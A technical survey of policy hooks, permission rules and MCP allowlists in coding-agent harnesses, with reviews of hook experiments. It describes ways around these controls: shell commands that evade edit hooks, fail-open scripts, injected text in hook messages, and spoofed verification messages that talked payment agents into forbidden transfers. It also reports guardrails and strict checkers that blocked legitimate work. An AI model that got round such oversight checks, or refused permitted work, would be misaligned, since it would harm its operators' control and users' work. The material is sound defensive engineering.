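Vendors also add tools after an organisation has written its rules. Claude Code's Monitor tool can start shell commands, but a `Bash` matcher did not cover those commands before version 2.1.314. A hook without a matcher runs on almost every tool, including new ones, but its script has to handle tools its author did not know about.

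Hook coverage can change quickly, as it did in Codex. In early April 2026, a user reported that file edits made with Codex's `apply_patch` tool did not trigger hooks. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Hooks Graduate to Stable*, writes that version 0.124.0 extended hooks to these edits and to MCP tools later that month. OpenAI's documentation still said on 11 May that `PreToolUse` covered only the shell tool, but the 26 May copy included file edits and MCP tools. Between those dates, Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Hooks*, described coverage of edits and MCP calls as intermittent. Because these accounts conflict, a team can only be sure what its hooks cover by testing the version it has installed.

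serpro69, in *ADR 0005*, a project's record of its design decisions, also lists Codex's file-reading tool among those that hooks could not intercept in April. A hook could therefore check a shell command that printed a password file, but not a direct read of the same file. The project recorded the gap as accepted.

Vaughan suggests having Codex edit files through shell commands when the check matters, since hooks covered those more reliably. But the model still chooses the tool, so this depends on it following an instruction. Vaughan's other suggestion, a check in front of the MCP server itself, does not depend on the model's compliance.

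A hook can also be temporarily inactive. When someone changes the definition of a Codex hook that an administrator did not supply, Codex skips the hook until the user reviews it again. A team that tightens a shared hook can therefore leave each developer without the check until they approve the new version. Cursor's cloud agents sometimes start in a read-only environment where hooks do not run. The agents cannot change files during those turns, but hooks cannot stop them from reading files.

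### Other routes to the same effect

Anthropic's guide includes a hook that stops the `Edit` and `Write` tools from changing sensitive files, such as `.env`, where many projects keep passwords. Anthropic points out that the agent can still change these files with shell commands. A permission rule that denies edits to these files also blocks some of those commands, but not all.

*Rebuild Dossier* (2026), which uses hooks to make coding agents follow a written specification, confirmed the same gap in a test. Its hook checked the arguments of tool calls and missed files written through the shell. The paper proposes changing the files' permissions, which apply no matter which tool writes to them.

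Some content reaches the model without a tool call, so hooks on tools do not run. When a developer mentions a file with `@` in a prompt, Claude Code inserts the file's contents directly, without triggering a hook on the `Read` tool. A permission rule that denies reading the file still applies. From version 2.1.299, an administrator can also turn the insertion off, so that the model has to request the file through a tool. A hook on the `Skill` tool runs when the model loads a skill, but not when the developer types the skill's name as a command. A hook on the `UserPromptExpansion` event covers that case.

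If a hook can't prevent every unwanted change, it can look for changes afterwards. Anthropic suggests a `Stop` hook that scans the project folder once per turn, or a hook on the shell tools that lists modified files with `git status`. By default, `git status` leaves out files that Git ignores, which in many projects include `.env`, to keep passwords out of the repository. A hook has to check such files directly. Claude Code can also attach a list of changed files to a shell command's result, but Anthropic says not to use it to enforce a policy because the list may be incomplete.

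### Rules that match a command's text

A hook that runs on every shell command still has to allow or block each one, usually based on its text. A list of forbidden patterns covers only the forms its author thought of. A script in the repository or a program the agent has just written can have the same effect as a forbidden command without matching any of the patterns.

Adding patterns helps with common mistakes but also blocks more harmless commands. One of Vaughan's example hooks for Codex refuses any command that contains the word `truncate`, even a search of the source code for a function with that name.

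A stricter hook could accept a short list of known commands and refuse everything else. Its mistakes would then mostly be unnecessary refusals. But accepted commands such as `npm test` can still have effects that their text does not show.

In Claude Code, a hook's `if` condition also matches text, but only on a best-effort basis, so it is better to leave it out of a policy hook. The script then runs for every call that fits the matcher, which takes slightly more time but removes one possible source of error.

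Anthropic recommends permission rules for hard limits. Claude Code evaluates these rules itself, so they don't depend on a script that could be missing, crash or time out. But a rule about a shell command still matches the command's text, so only a rule that denies a whole tool works however the command is worded.

A hook that uses a model to check commands can recognise the purpose of a command that no pattern covers, but the model may misinterpret the command or give a different result for the same command another time. Cursor uses a fast model for these checks, and Claude Code by default uses the model it assigns to background tasks, so the checking model may be less capable than the one that wrote the command. Such a hook works better alongside a fixed rule than as a replacement for one.

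### How rare failures add up

A low failure rate can still matter if an agent often attempts something forbidden. As a hypothetical example, suppose that a hook should block 1,000 calls and fails open on 0.1% of them, with each failure independent of the others. The hook blocks any one call with a probability of 0.999, and all 1,000 with a probability of 0.999^1000, or about 0.37. The probability that at least one call gets through is therefore:

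1 − (1 − 0.001)^1000 ≈ 0.63

If a hook fails to block one in 1,000 forbidden calls, and the failures are independent, the chance that at least one gets through in 1,000 attempts is about 63%. To reduce that chance to 1%, the failure rate would have to be about one in 100,000. The 1,000 attempts include only calls that the hook should block, so an agent that rarely attempts anything forbidden would take a long time to reach that number.

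In practice, hook failures are often correlated. A mistyped path disables a hook for every call on that machine. If one machine in 1,000 has this fault, the hook blocks nothing there but works correctly on the other 999. In the Cursor case with malformed JSON, the failure depended on the wording of the command. An attacker who could influence that wording through prompt injection might make the hook fail far more often than 0.1% of the time.

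If two checks each fail on 0.1% of calls, independently of each other, both fail on one call in a million. The probability that at least one of the 1,000 calls gets through is then about 0.1%, compared with 63% for a single check. Two scripts that both depend on `jq` are not independent, because both fail on a machine without `jq`. A hook and a permission rule come closer to independence, since the rule does not need a script.

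### Testing a hook

When a hook runs without an error and does not block the action, Claude Code shows nothing in the conversation. A hook that never runs looks the same, so a quiet session doesn't show that the hook works. A team can check whether the hook runs by breaking it on purpose in a disposable copy of a project.

Before that, it helps to run the script by hand. Anthropic's guide shows how to send the script a sample request and read its exit code. The samples should include a call the script must block, one it must leave alone, and one with quotation marks and line breaks. The same requests then need to be run through the agent itself, because the script in the Windows case passed its test by hand but failed in use.

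You can test whether a hook fails open by renaming its script and asking the agent to run a harmless command, such as `ls`. With `onFailure: "block"`, Claude Code should refuse and give the missing script as the reason. If `ls` runs, the hook fails open. For a hook that calls a policy server, stopping the server tests the same thing.

To test a stalled hook, a user can set a short time limit in the hook's settings, make the script wait longer than that, and repeat the harmless command. Claude Code should again block the command, this time with a message that the hook timed out.

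**Checksums can show whether an edit got past the hook.** After restoring the script, the tester records a checksum, a short value computed from a file's contents, for every file the policy protects, including those Git ignores. The tester then asks the agent to change one of these files, without telling it which tool to use, and computes the checksums again. If a checksum changes, an edit got through, even if the hook's log shows no such call. An unchanged file shows only that this attempt failed, so the test should cover each tool that can write files, including the shell. The test also needs repeating on every operating system in use and after updates, which can add tools or change which ones a matcher covers.

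## What experiments with hooks have measured

A team can fairly easily test whether its own hook blocks a call. It needs a larger experiment to measure whether the hook improves agents' output and how much legitimate work it blocks. Most of the experiments published in 2026 are small, and most were run by the people who built the hook.

### A hook against outdated dependencies

Most software depends on packages that other people publish. A project lists these dependencies in a file called a manifest, often with a version for each. A coding agent that fills in the versions from memory may choose releases that were current when its model was trained but are now outdated. *YUL* (Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus, 2026) presents a hook from KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm that blocks such versions.

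When the agent is about to write a manifest, YUL looks up every dependency in the public registry that hosts it. It blocks the write if a version is older than the newest stable release, if a range of versions excludes that release, or if the package does not exist. The message to the model includes the correction, such as replacing version 1.26.4 of the Python package NumPy with 2.5.4. YUL then checks the next attempt the same way. It also checks versions in commands such as `npm install react@19.3.1`, but allows `npm install react` because that installs the newest release.

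The experiment had 60 tasks, ten for each of six package ecosystems. Each prompt asked for a feature that a popular package could provide, without mentioning the package or the manifest. Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenCode with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash each attempted every task three times with the hook and three times without it, for 720 runs in total. Sharma and colleagues left out runs in which the agent never declared the expected package, usually because it had written the feature itself.

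Without the hook, 42 of Opus's 146 valid runs (29%) contained a stale version, as did 54 of DeepSeek's 139 (39%). With the hook, the agents first tried a stale version about as often, in 42 of 144 Opus runs and 54 of 148 DeepSeek runs. After the hook's message, 39 of those Opus runs and 52 of those DeepSeek runs ended on the latest release.

| Ecosystem | Opus, stale without hook | Opus, corrected with hook | DeepSeek, stale without hook | DeepSeek, corrected with hook |
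| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| GitHub Actions | 30 of 30 | 29 of 29 | 30 of 30 | 27 of 29 |
| Maven (Java) | 6 of 30 | 5 of 6 | 19 of 30 | 22 of 22 |
| Cargo (Rust) | 3 of 26 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 25 | 2 of 2 |
| Go | 3 of 30 | 2 of 2 | 3 of 23 | 1 of 1 |
| npm (JavaScript) | 0 of 9 | None stale | 0 of 8 | None stale |
| PyPI (Python) | 0 of 21 | None stale | 0 of 23 | None stale |
| All | 42 of 146 | 39 of 42 | 54 of 139 | 52 of 54 |

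Most of Opus's result comes from GitHub Actions, which are reusable steps for automated jobs on GitHub. No package manager command looks up their versions, and both agents wrote the version numbers from memory, for example `actions/checkout@v4` when the latest release was v7.0.1. The hook corrected essentially the same mistake 29 times for Opus over ten tasks.

Outside GitHub Actions, Opus declared a stale version in only 12 of 116 runs without the hook, and the hook corrected 10 of 13 stale runs. A standard 95% confidence interval for that 77% is about 50% to 92%, even if repeated runs of one task count as independent. The evidence from DeepSeek is stronger, because the hook corrected all 25 of its stale runs outside GitHub Actions, 22 of them in Maven. Without the hook, DeepSeek looked up versions on Maven Central in only 14 of 30 runs, compared with 24 of 30 for Opus.

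The totals understate the hook's effect in one respect, because they count only the package each task was about. In one DeepSeek run, YUL corrected four GitHub Actions, but the table includes only one. But the experiment didn't test an agent that was only told to use the latest releases. Sharma and colleagues say that such prompting sometimes works, so an instruction alone might produce part of the improvement.

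### Why the results fall short of a guarantee

According to the paper, YUL "guarantees that no stale dependency is ever written, downloaded and executed". In the experiment, 5 of 96 stale runs did not end on the latest release.

Two of these were Opus runs in Cargo. The agent had put a stale version in the manifest's section for platform-specific dependencies, and YUL did not parse that section. YUL's developers can fix this because a Cargo manifest has a fixed set of ways to declare a dependency. They cannot do the same for Python's older `setup.py` format, which is a program and can assemble the list of dependencies as it runs, as happened in one DeepSeek run.

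Another Opus run, in Maven, kept an older version for compatibility. In the last two runs, DeepSeek treated the hook's message as untrustworthy. The paper does not explain how these three runs finished without the latest release even though the hook checks every retry. The agents may not have bypassed the hook, since an agent can also give up on the dependency.

A manifest that passes the check can still lead to a stale installation. YUL accepts an open-ended range such as `pandas>=2`, but the package manager may choose an older release, for instance if a lockfile records one. The paper describes checks only on file writes and package manager commands, not on scripts that edit the manifest. The data support the narrower claim that the hook corrected most of the stale versions it could recognise.

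Both agents sometimes chose an old release on purpose for compatibility, such as a Kotlin version that still works with Java 7, or a Go package whose later releases need a newer Go than the machine had. A developer might well call it a false block if the hook rejected such a choice, but the experiment counted any move to the latest release as a success. It did not measure whether the finished projects worked.

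### How models treat a hook's message

DeepSeek suspected that the hook's message was a prompt injection in 9 of 30 GitHub Actions runs and 2 Maven runs. YUL recommended releases newer than the model's training data, and it identified the GitHub Actions releases by commit hashes, which the model could not check from memory. In one run, DeepSeek doubted a database version because it "doesn't sound real". In another, it compared the hashes with GitHub's official tags and accepted the correction.

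Opus applied the same kind of correction without voicing suspicion. Sharma and colleagues attribute the difference to how each harness presents the message. Claude Code labels it as coming from a hook, and they found that the system prompt of version 2.1.287 tells the model to treat hook feedback "as coming from the user". OpenCode returned YUL's text as an error from the file-writing tool, with no sign of who had written it, and an unexplained instruction inside a tool result looks much like an attack to the model.

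This explanation is plausible, but the experiment cannot confirm it because the model and the harness changed together. Running DeepSeek in both harnesses, or changing only the label in OpenCode, would separate their effects.

If the explanation is right, giving hook messages the user's authority makes a policy more effective because the model spends less effort disputing a refusal and is more likely to make the correction. A team using another harness could get some of this benefit by naming the hook in its message and saying where the model can verify the correction.

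An attacker can use the same authority. Repositories, plugins and skills can all supply hooks for Claude Code, and a hook can send the model text without blocking anything. Anthropic documents (November 2026) that plain text from a `SessionStart` hook becomes context that the model can see and act on. A hostile hook script can already run code under the developer's account, and the text it sends could also influence what code the model writes and what the model does with remote services. A hook that only queries a web server runs no outside code on the machine, but whoever controls the server may be able to send text to the model.

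A non-malicious hook can create a similar problem by repeating unchecked text. If a security scanner's message quotes a line from a downloaded file, any instruction in that line reaches the model as part of feedback it has been told to trust. An attacker controls much less of a fixed message that contains only a rule number and a file path. Sharma and colleagues did not test malicious hooks, so how readily models would follow one remains unmeasured.

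### A hook that checks install commands

In *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, Bagmar and Saraf (2026) tested deliberate attacks on dependencies. They altered projects' setup files so that an agent following them would install a misspelled package, a package from an untrusted server or a version with a known vulnerability. In June 2026 they asked agents in nine combinations of harness and model to set up the project and install its dependencies.

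The agents caught nearly all the obvious misspellings, but none of the nine combinations declined a vulnerable version in 270 runs. The harness also made a large difference. Opus 4.8 caught a package from an untrusted local server in all 10 runs with Claude Code but in only 9 of 30 with GitHub's Copilot CLI. When the untrusted server was on the internet, Sonnet 4.6 caught the package in none of 10 runs with Claude Code and all 10 with Copilot CLI. Because these comparisons held the model and the repository constant, they support the idea that a harness can change how a model evaluates what it reads.

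Bagmar and Saraf then wrote a hook of about 400 lines for Claude Code. Before the shell runs a `pip install` command, which installs Python packages, the hook applies seven checks:

- whether the name closely resembles that of a popular package;
- whether the package exists on PyPI, the main Python registry;
- whether it first appeared less than 30 days ago;
- whether the command uses an untrusted source;
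- whether a requirements file redirects the installation;
- whether the command replaces pip's configuration file;
- whether the chosen version has a known vulnerability that a later release fixes.

A problem on any of them blocks the command. The hook caught 10 of the 11 attack scenarios. It missed one in which a program's error message recommended installing a real but unrelated package, because nothing in the command showed where the recommendation had come from. All the agents had refused that installation in every run, apparently because they noticed that the project's files did not list the package. However, the hook caught the vulnerable versions that every agent had installed.

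The score of ten out of eleven doesn't show how well the hook would handle other scenarios, because Bagmar and Saraf built it for these ones. They say that the test measures "construction rather than generalization". They also report a single verdict per scenario, not a rate over repeated agent runs.

One of the ten successes looks doubtful. In that scenario, the README tells the agent to run `make setup`, which changes pip's configuration and then installs the packages. According to the published description, the hook allows every command that is not itself a pip installation, so it would seem to catch this attack only if the agent ran the installation command directly. Bagmar and Saraf acknowledge that the hook misses other ways of installing packages without naming them, and propose checking the final list of packages to be installed instead of the command's text.

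They also tested written instructions, which YUL's experiment did not. With three Codex models, a prompt about package sources raised detection of a hidden untrusted source from 0% to 93%, but detection of a vulnerable version stayed at 0%. A separate prompt about versions raised Sonnet 4.6's refusals from 2 of 10 to 10 of 10. Instructions can therefore work well for the risk they name, but a hook can cover several risks without relying on the model to apply an instruction for each.

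### When the newest release is the dangerous one

The YUL hook requires the latest release, while Bagmar and Saraf's hook accepts an older one unless it has a known vulnerability with a fix available. Sharma and colleagues cite earlier research in which systems with outdated dependencies were four times as likely to have security problems. That finding supports updating in general, but it does not show that the newest release is always the safest choice.

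Bagmar and Saraf cite the 2026 compromise of the Python package LiteLLM, in which malicious versions reached more than 119,000 downloads in under three hours. If the newest stable release in the registry is malicious, a hook like YUL blocks the older, safe version and recommends the malicious one. The 30-day check in Bagmar and Saraf's hook would not necessarily help, because it uses the date the package first appeared rather than the version's release date.

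Some projects delay automatic updates for a few days after a release so that others have time to discover problems. Sharma and colleagues object that this delay leaves known flaws unpatched for longer. A hook could balance the two risks by requiring the newest release that is at least a few days old, with an exception for urgent security fixes, but neither paper tests such a rule.

### Policy checks on a payment agent

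*Before the Tool Call* evaluates a policy check on an agent that handles bank transfers rather than a coding agent. Its author discloses having founded APort Technologies, which makes the check. For the test, participants in a public contest with prize money tried to talk the agent into making transfers in a simulated bank.

The paper compares the contest's easiest level, where the policy allowed payments to anyone, with its hardest, where the policy allowed none. Participants succeeded in 74.6% of 788 attempts at the easiest level and in none of 879 at the hardest. The check ran at both levels, so the comparison is between two policies, not between having a check and having none. The lack of successes at the hardest level shows that the check ran reliably, but not that it can tell a permitted payment from a forbidden one. Participants also chose which level to attempt, so the comparison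 was not randomized.

*APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026), also by the company's founder, provides a better comparison. Uchibeke replayed 4,371 attacks from the contest against 14 models, with and without the check. At the three levels where the policy allowed only some recipients, money went to a forbidden recipient in 140 of 76,842 runs without the check and in none of 69,297 with it. Payments still succeeded in 25,370 runs with the check, so it was not simply blocking all of them.

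Without the check, forbidden transfers happened in about 0.18% of runs, far below the 74.6% in the earlier paper. The 140 cases came from 24 of the contest's 790 relevant sessions, and one session produced 67 of them. Runs based on the same session are not independent, so Uchibeke calculates the uncertainty by session. When an event never occurs in *n* independent trials, the upper 95% limit on its rate is roughly 3/*n*. No forbidden transfers occurred with the check, so the limit is 3/790, or 0.38% of sessions. Without the check, they occurred in 24 of the 790 sessions, or 3%.

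Most of the forbidden transfers came from messages that imitated the result of a recipient check. These messages fooled seven of the models at least once, presumably because the payee seemed to be already verified. The policy check compared the actual recipient with the approved list and ignored the conversation. A hook that checks only a call's arguments also ignores the conversation.

### Delay, false blocks and lost work

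Hooks add little delay. *Before the Tool Call* reports a median of 53 milliseconds for a decision on the company's servers, not counting the network, and 174 milliseconds on the local machine. The local check was slower mainly because it started a Python process each time. *CATP* (2026) measured a policy hook in Claude Code and Codex. The bare start-up and hook call took about 145 milliseconds, and the policy hook added a median of about 85, for a total of roughly 230 milliseconds per call. At that rate, a task with 22 tool calls would take about five seconds longer. A hook that queries package registries or a second model may be slower, and neither Sharma and colleagues nor Bagmar and Saraf report their hooks' delay.

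False blocks matter more, and few studies measure them. Bagmar and Saraf ran their name and source checks on the 1,000 most downloaded PyPI packages and wrongly flagged five, or 0.5%. One was `tomli`, whose name is one letter away from `toml`, another popular package. The rate is per package, so a team that regularly installs one of the five would be wrongly blocked each time. The test did not include less popular packages, whose names might resemble a popular one more often. Uchibeke states that his data cannot be used to estimate how often legitimate payments would be blocked, because every request in them came from an attack.

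In *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026) gives one of the few accounts of hooks in daily use. For six weeks he recorded how three coding agents worked on his personal repository, where a hook checked shell commands for destructive patterns. The hook blocked a harmless documentation edit that quoted a forbidden command, and the same false block recurred weeks later. It also missed a destructive Git command when extra options came before the part it searched for. In 74 session transcripts, it blocked 13 of 19 recursive deletions and all four forced pushes, which overwrite the history on a server. The paper does not report how many of those deletions would have done harm, so it is unclear how many of the 13 blocks were correct.

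Two other studies measure the effect on legitimate work, though neither used ordinary hook scripts. *AgentGuard* (2026) added 15 guardrails, learned from agents' past misbehaviour, to Claude Code. Reviewers found that these made 129 runs safer, but 29 of those runs also lost legitimate work, as did 26 runs that became no safer. Typically the agent gave up after a guardrail stopped it, even though it could have finished part of the task safely. Average spending rose by only 2.5% and tool calls by 4.1%.

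*TACT-Bench* (2026) compares two programs that check the tool calls of conversational agents. One blocked 7.1% of the calls it checked, and the other blocked 32.2%. Some blocks in ordinary conversations were correct, for instance because the agent had skipped a required confirmation. But in 101 ordinary conversations (8.1%), the stricter program never approved a call that the user was entitled to, and 100 of those conversations failed. The more lenient program had no such cases. A hook that blocks more calls may therefore work less well, so the number of blocked calls is not enough to judge a hook.

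None of these studies follows many developers doing ordinary programming work both with and without a hook. An organisation that wants to know its own rate of false blocks has to log refusals and have someone review a sample.

### Whether the agent still makes the mistake

A hook that forbids an action has no visible effect if the agent never attempts that action. *Rebuild Dossier* compared the agent's behaviour in OpenCode on the same task with a hook on and off, and found almost no difference. It did not repeat the comparison in Claude Code.

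Hassanzadeh Aliabadi tested this by replaying five past failures in copies of his repository, with and without the fix he had added for each. Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed four of the five tasks, and only one failure recurred without its fix. In that task, the agent left outdated counts in the documentation in all three runs without the fix. The fix, a check that runs before Git accepts a commit, prevented this in both runs that completed the task with it.

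The destructive Git command that the hook was written to block did not appear in any of six replays, so the hook had nothing to block. This is weak evidence that the danger has passed. With zero cases in six independent runs, the true rate could still be as high as 39% at the 95% confidence level. The replays also used different models from the original failures, and the reconstructed prompt may have lacked whatever triggered the mistake.

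He recommends recording which model version made each rule necessary and replaying the failure after an upgrade. His 30 main replays took ten minutes and cost about $3.55. A punctuation rule is easy to drop after a few clean runs, but it makes sense to require much more evidence before removing a hook that protects uncommitted work. The hook adds a fraction of a second to each command, while one mistake could destroy hours of work.

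## How allowlists and registries decide which tools may run

A hook checks a tool call when the model makes it. An allowlist can act earlier, by keeping an MCP server from starting or by hiding a tool from the model. By default, Claude Code lets any user connect any server, according to Anthropic's *Control MCP server access for your organization* (copy of September 2026).

### Three decisions before a tool runs

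A company might connect its agents to an issue tracker through an MCP server with tools that search, read and delete tickets. The harness runs three checks before the model can delete a ticket.

The first check is whether the server may start. This matters most for a local server, because starting it runs its code under the developer's account even if the model never calls a tool. Claude Code makes this check before it loads a server and repeats it when a user reconnects the server or turns it back on.

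The harness then decides which of the server's tools to describe to the model. In a similar example from Google's *Gemini CLI for the enterprise* (copy of August 2026), a guide to Google's command-line agent, an `includeTools` list offers the model `code-search` and `get-ticket-details` but not `delete-ticket`. According to OpenAI's *Model Context Protocol* (copy of May 2026), Codex applies its `disabled_tools` setting after `enabled_tools`, so a tool on both lists is unavailable.

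Finally, the harness decides whether a particular call may run. Permission rules and hooks apply at this stage and can, for example, allow an agent to delete only test tickets.

Products use the word "allowlist" for more than one of these decisions. Cursor's *Model and Integration Management* (copy of August 2026) describes a team dashboard list that blocks every server not on it. It also describes an `mcpAllowlist` in a settings file, with entries such as `server:tool`, and calls it an auto-run list. The name suggests that this second list controls which tools run without a prompt, so an administrator who wants to block servers would use the dashboard list.

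### Hiding a tool or refusing a call

Gemini CLI can hide a tool from the model or block specific calls to it. In Google's *Policy engine*, a rule that denies a tool outright removes it from what the model sees, while a rule that denies only certain arguments leaves the tool visible and blocks calls that use them. Google describes hiding the tool as more secure and notes that it also saves space in the model's context.

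Hiding a tool is stronger partly because, unlike a rule on arguments, it does not depend on how the model words the call. It also avoids the refusal message, which Anthropic observed typically leads the model in Claude Code to try something else. Hiding also keeps the tool's description, which the server's supplier writes and which could carry a prompt injection, out of the conversation.

Hiding a tool, like denying the shell tool outright, also removes its harmless uses. If a database server has one tool that accepts any query, hiding it to prevent deletions also prevents reading. To allow reading but not deletions, the company has to check each query or connect with a database account that cannot delete.

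Neither approach blocks an action that the agent can also perform through the shell. Suppose the harness hides `delete-ticket`, but the developer is logged in to the tracker's command-line program. The agent can then delete the ticket with a shell command that uses the developer's permissions and no MCP tool. Hiding the tool still prevents some accidents, since the model is less likely to delete a ticket when it has no tool for doing so. To rule out deletion, the company has to remove the account's permission to delete tickets or block the shell's access to the credentials.

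In Gemini CLI, a rule that hides tools can fail to match if the server's name contains an underscore. The CLI combines the server and tool names into one name with the prefix `mcp_`, and its policy parser reads the text between that prefix and the next underscore as the server's name. It therefore reads `my_tracker` as `my`. Google warns that rules can then fail silently, and advises using hyphens in server names instead.

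### "Registry only" in GitHub Copilot

Copilot's "Registry only" policy limits developers to the servers in a catalogue that their company runs. It works as follows:

1. The company sets up a registry. GitHub's *MCP registry and allowlist controls for VS Code Stable in public preview* suggests Microsoft's Azure API Center or a self-hosted copy of the open-source MCP Registry.
2. An administrator enters the registry's address in GitHub's settings. For Azure API Center, GitHub's *Restrict MCP server access to a custom registry* warns against including the final part of the path, because Copilot adds it and the registry would return an error.
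3. The administrator changes the policy from "Allow all", the default, to "Registry only". Under "Allow all", the registry's servers are only recommendations.
4. The developer's client, such as the editor VS Code, fetches the policy and the list of servers.
5. The client compares the ID of each configured server with the IDs in the registry. For local servers the two must match exactly.
6. If the ID is missing from the registry, the client blocks the server at run time. The developer can still install it.

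The comparison in step 5 is the weak point because developers can edit the configuration file that holds the ID. GitHub's *MCP private registry enforcement* calls an allowlist in managed settings the more secure method. GitHub's comparison of the two methods describes the registry as a public preview that is "not prioritized for development".

In September 2025, GitHub promised stricter checks in *Internal MCP registry and allowlist controls for VS Code Insiders*. From October, clients would check a local server's command path, arguments and environment variables. The current documentation still lists only names and IDs. The announcement for VS Code Stable described a check of both name and URL for remote servers, but the current page makes no exception for them. It is safer to assume that "Registry only" checks only a server's name or ID.

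Support has also varied by client:

- In September 2025, VS Code Insiders, the early-release edition of the editor, began blocking servers outside the registry. The stable edition displayed the registry but let every server run.
- In October 2025, GitHub's *MCP registry and allowlist controls for Copilot in JetBrains, Eclipse, and Xcode* (2025) announced an early preview for those three development environments, with matching by name.
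- Blocking later reached the stable edition of VS Code. Visual Studio, a separate Microsoft product, could at that point only display the registry.
- GitHub's *Copilot CLI supports custom registry based MCP allowlists* extended the policy to Copilot's command-line agent as a public preview.
- In July 2026, GitHub's *Enterprise managed-settings.json is generally available* (2026) introduced the central settings file for VS Code and Copilot CLI.
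- In August 2026, GitHub's *MCP allowlists in enterprise managed settings* (2026) added server lists to that file. The Copilot app, Copilot CLI and VS Code enforce them.

As of August, the stronger method did not cover JetBrains, Eclipse, Xcode or Visual Studio, though GitHub plans to add clients. Until then, a company whose developers use those products must either rely on a registry policy that developers can bypass with an edit or move those developers to a covered client.

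### What the stronger Copilot list checks

Each entry in the managed list identifies a server by its URL, by the exact command and arguments that start it, or by its name. GitHub includes names only for convenience and says that they are not a security control, since users can rename servers. The client converts URLs to a standard form before comparing them, so respelling an address does not evade a rule. The client blocks a server if its configuration is malformed or unverifiable.

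If a company has both a registry and a managed list, the managed list takes precedence from VS Code 1.145 onward, according to Microsoft's *Manage AI settings in enterprise environments* (copy of November 2026). A server on the list can run even if it is not in the registry, and being in the registry does not exempt a server from the list. Developers can still use the registry to find servers. VS Code checks commands and URLs again after filling in any variables, so a variable in a server's address cannot redirect an approved entry.

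This precedence applies only to servers that the editor manages, not to those belonging to the Agent Host, the separate process that runs agent sessions. VS Code can also run Claude and Codex as agents, but neither enforces Copilot's managed settings, so VS Code disables both by default wherever those settings apply. From version 1.147, an administrator can permit them, but their sessions then run without the managed MCP controls. Anderson's requirement that a check always be invoked must therefore be met in each harness separately, because a list enforced by one harness has no effect in another.

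### What a match establishes

An allowlist entry describes a server that someone has reviewed. The harness has to check whether the server it is about to use is the same one, and each method of checking is incomplete.

| Match by | What a match establishes | What it leaves unchecked |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Name or ID | The configuration uses an approved label | The program or address behind the label |
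| URL | The harness connects to an approved address | The code running there, which its operator can change, and the account the harness uses |
| Launch command | The harness starts the server with approved text | The file that the command runs, the environment variables and, if the text gives no version, the release |
| Package name | The server comes from an approved package | Which release of the package runs |
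| Package version | The configuration requests an approved release | Other packages that the release installs, and whether the release is safe |
| Content hash | The files are identical to the reviewed ones | Mistakes in the review, anything the program downloads later, and its settings and credentials |

A content hash, which is a checksum of the files, is the most exact identifier, but it changes with every update, so somebody has to approve each release again. None of the server lists in this section supports matching by hash, so companies choose among names, URLs, commands and packages.

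When Claude Code matches by command, every argument has to agree, in order, so an entry for `npx -y server` does not cover the same command with one more option. (`npx` downloads and runs packages from the JavaScript registry npm.) The match checks only the text of the command, and the same text can have different effects. One of Anthropic's sample entries starts a file server with the argument `.`, meaning the current folder, so the approved command exposes whichever folder the developer is in. Another runs a Python script at a fixed path, and the entry would still match if somebody replaced the script.

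Anthropic notes in the November 2026 copy of its page that Claude Code also does not compare environment variables, some of which change the program Node.js loads when it starts. An approved command could therefore load code that nobody approved. Anthropic's remedy is for the administrator to define the whole server, including its variables, in `managed-mcp.json`.

The coding agent Amp checks a package's name against the registry and accepts any version, according to its *MCP Registry Allowlist* (copy of November 2026). It then blocks known variables and launcher options that can add packages, change their source or alter what runs. It allows other launcher options for compatibility, so this part of the check is a denylist and covers only the options that Amp's developers anticipated.

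Wildcards loosen a match further. Cursor joins a server's command and arguments into one line and compares it with entries in which `*` stands for any characters. Cursor suggests starting an entry with `*` so that it matches `npx` wherever it is installed, but such an entry doesn't establish which copy of `npx` runs. Cursor's example `*npx -y @acme/*` approves every package that the publisher `@acme` has released or will release. If all machines have the same setup, an entry can specify the full path and a fixed version, which approves much less.

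As of November, a Claude Code URL entry with a fully written hostname and no port covers only the standard port, while an entry with `*` in the hostname covers every port. Covering only the standard port is a sensible default for an allowlist, but it can leave a gap in a denylist. For example, an entry for `https://staging.example.com/*` does not block a server on port 8443 of the same machine. To block the host on every port and with any protocol, Anthropic gives the pattern `*://staging.example.com:*/*`.

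### One database server under each rule

Suppose a company has reviewed version 1.4.2 of a package called `@acme/db-reader`, whose only tool looks up orders in a database. Developers start the server under the name `db-reader` with `npx -y @acme/db-reader@1.4.2`, and it receives its database password through an environment variable. The supplier also hosts a remote version at a fixed address. Every rule accepts the server in this state. The table shows what happens after four changes. The URL row refers to the hosted version.

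| Rule | The developer renames the entry | A different server uses the name `db-reader` | The supplier releases version 1.5.0, which can also write | The password belongs to an account that can write |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Name | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| URL | Allowed | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed |
| Exact command | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed |
| Package name | Allowed | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed |
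| Package version | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed |
| Content hash | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed |

Matching by name gives the wrong result in the first two cases. It blocks the reviewed server because its new name isn't on the allowlist, and it allows an unreviewed server that uses a name already on the list.

The command rule stops the new release only because the command contains a version number. If the approved command ended in `@latest`, `npx` would fetch version 1.5.0 and the command would still match the rule. The URL rule cannot detect the new release because the supplier updates the hosted server without changing its address. The next section covers how approval can keep up with changing code.

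A list of approved tools helps here, whichever rule identifies the server. If the company shows the model only `query_orders`, the new write tool stays hidden until somebody adds it to the list. A list of forbidden tools would not hide it, because the tool did not exist when the list was written. The approved list would not help if the supplier changed what `query_orders` does.

None of the six rules detects the password that grants more access, because they all identify the server, which hasn't changed. The account the server uses determines what it can do to the database, so the database is the reliable place to forbid writing.

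Codex combines two of these rules, enabling a server only if both its name and its "identity", a command or URL, match an approved entry, according to OpenAI's *Managed configuration* (copy of June 2026). This would block the renamed server as well as a different program under the old name. But the documented identity for a local server includes the command without its arguments. If the approved command is just `npx`, the entry would presumably accept any package that `npx` can start, as long as the developer names the server `db-reader`. A company can avoid this by writing a small script that starts the exact release, storing it where developers cannot change it, and approving the script's full path.

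### Defaults and denylists in other products

The products also differ in what happens without a list and in whether they offer a denylist.

| Product | How it identifies a server | With no allowlist | Denylist |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Claude Code (November 2026) | URL, exact command or name | Any server can load | Overrides the allowlist |
| Copilot managed settings in VS Code (November 2026) | URL, exact command or name | The registry policy applies, if there is one | Overrides the allowlist |
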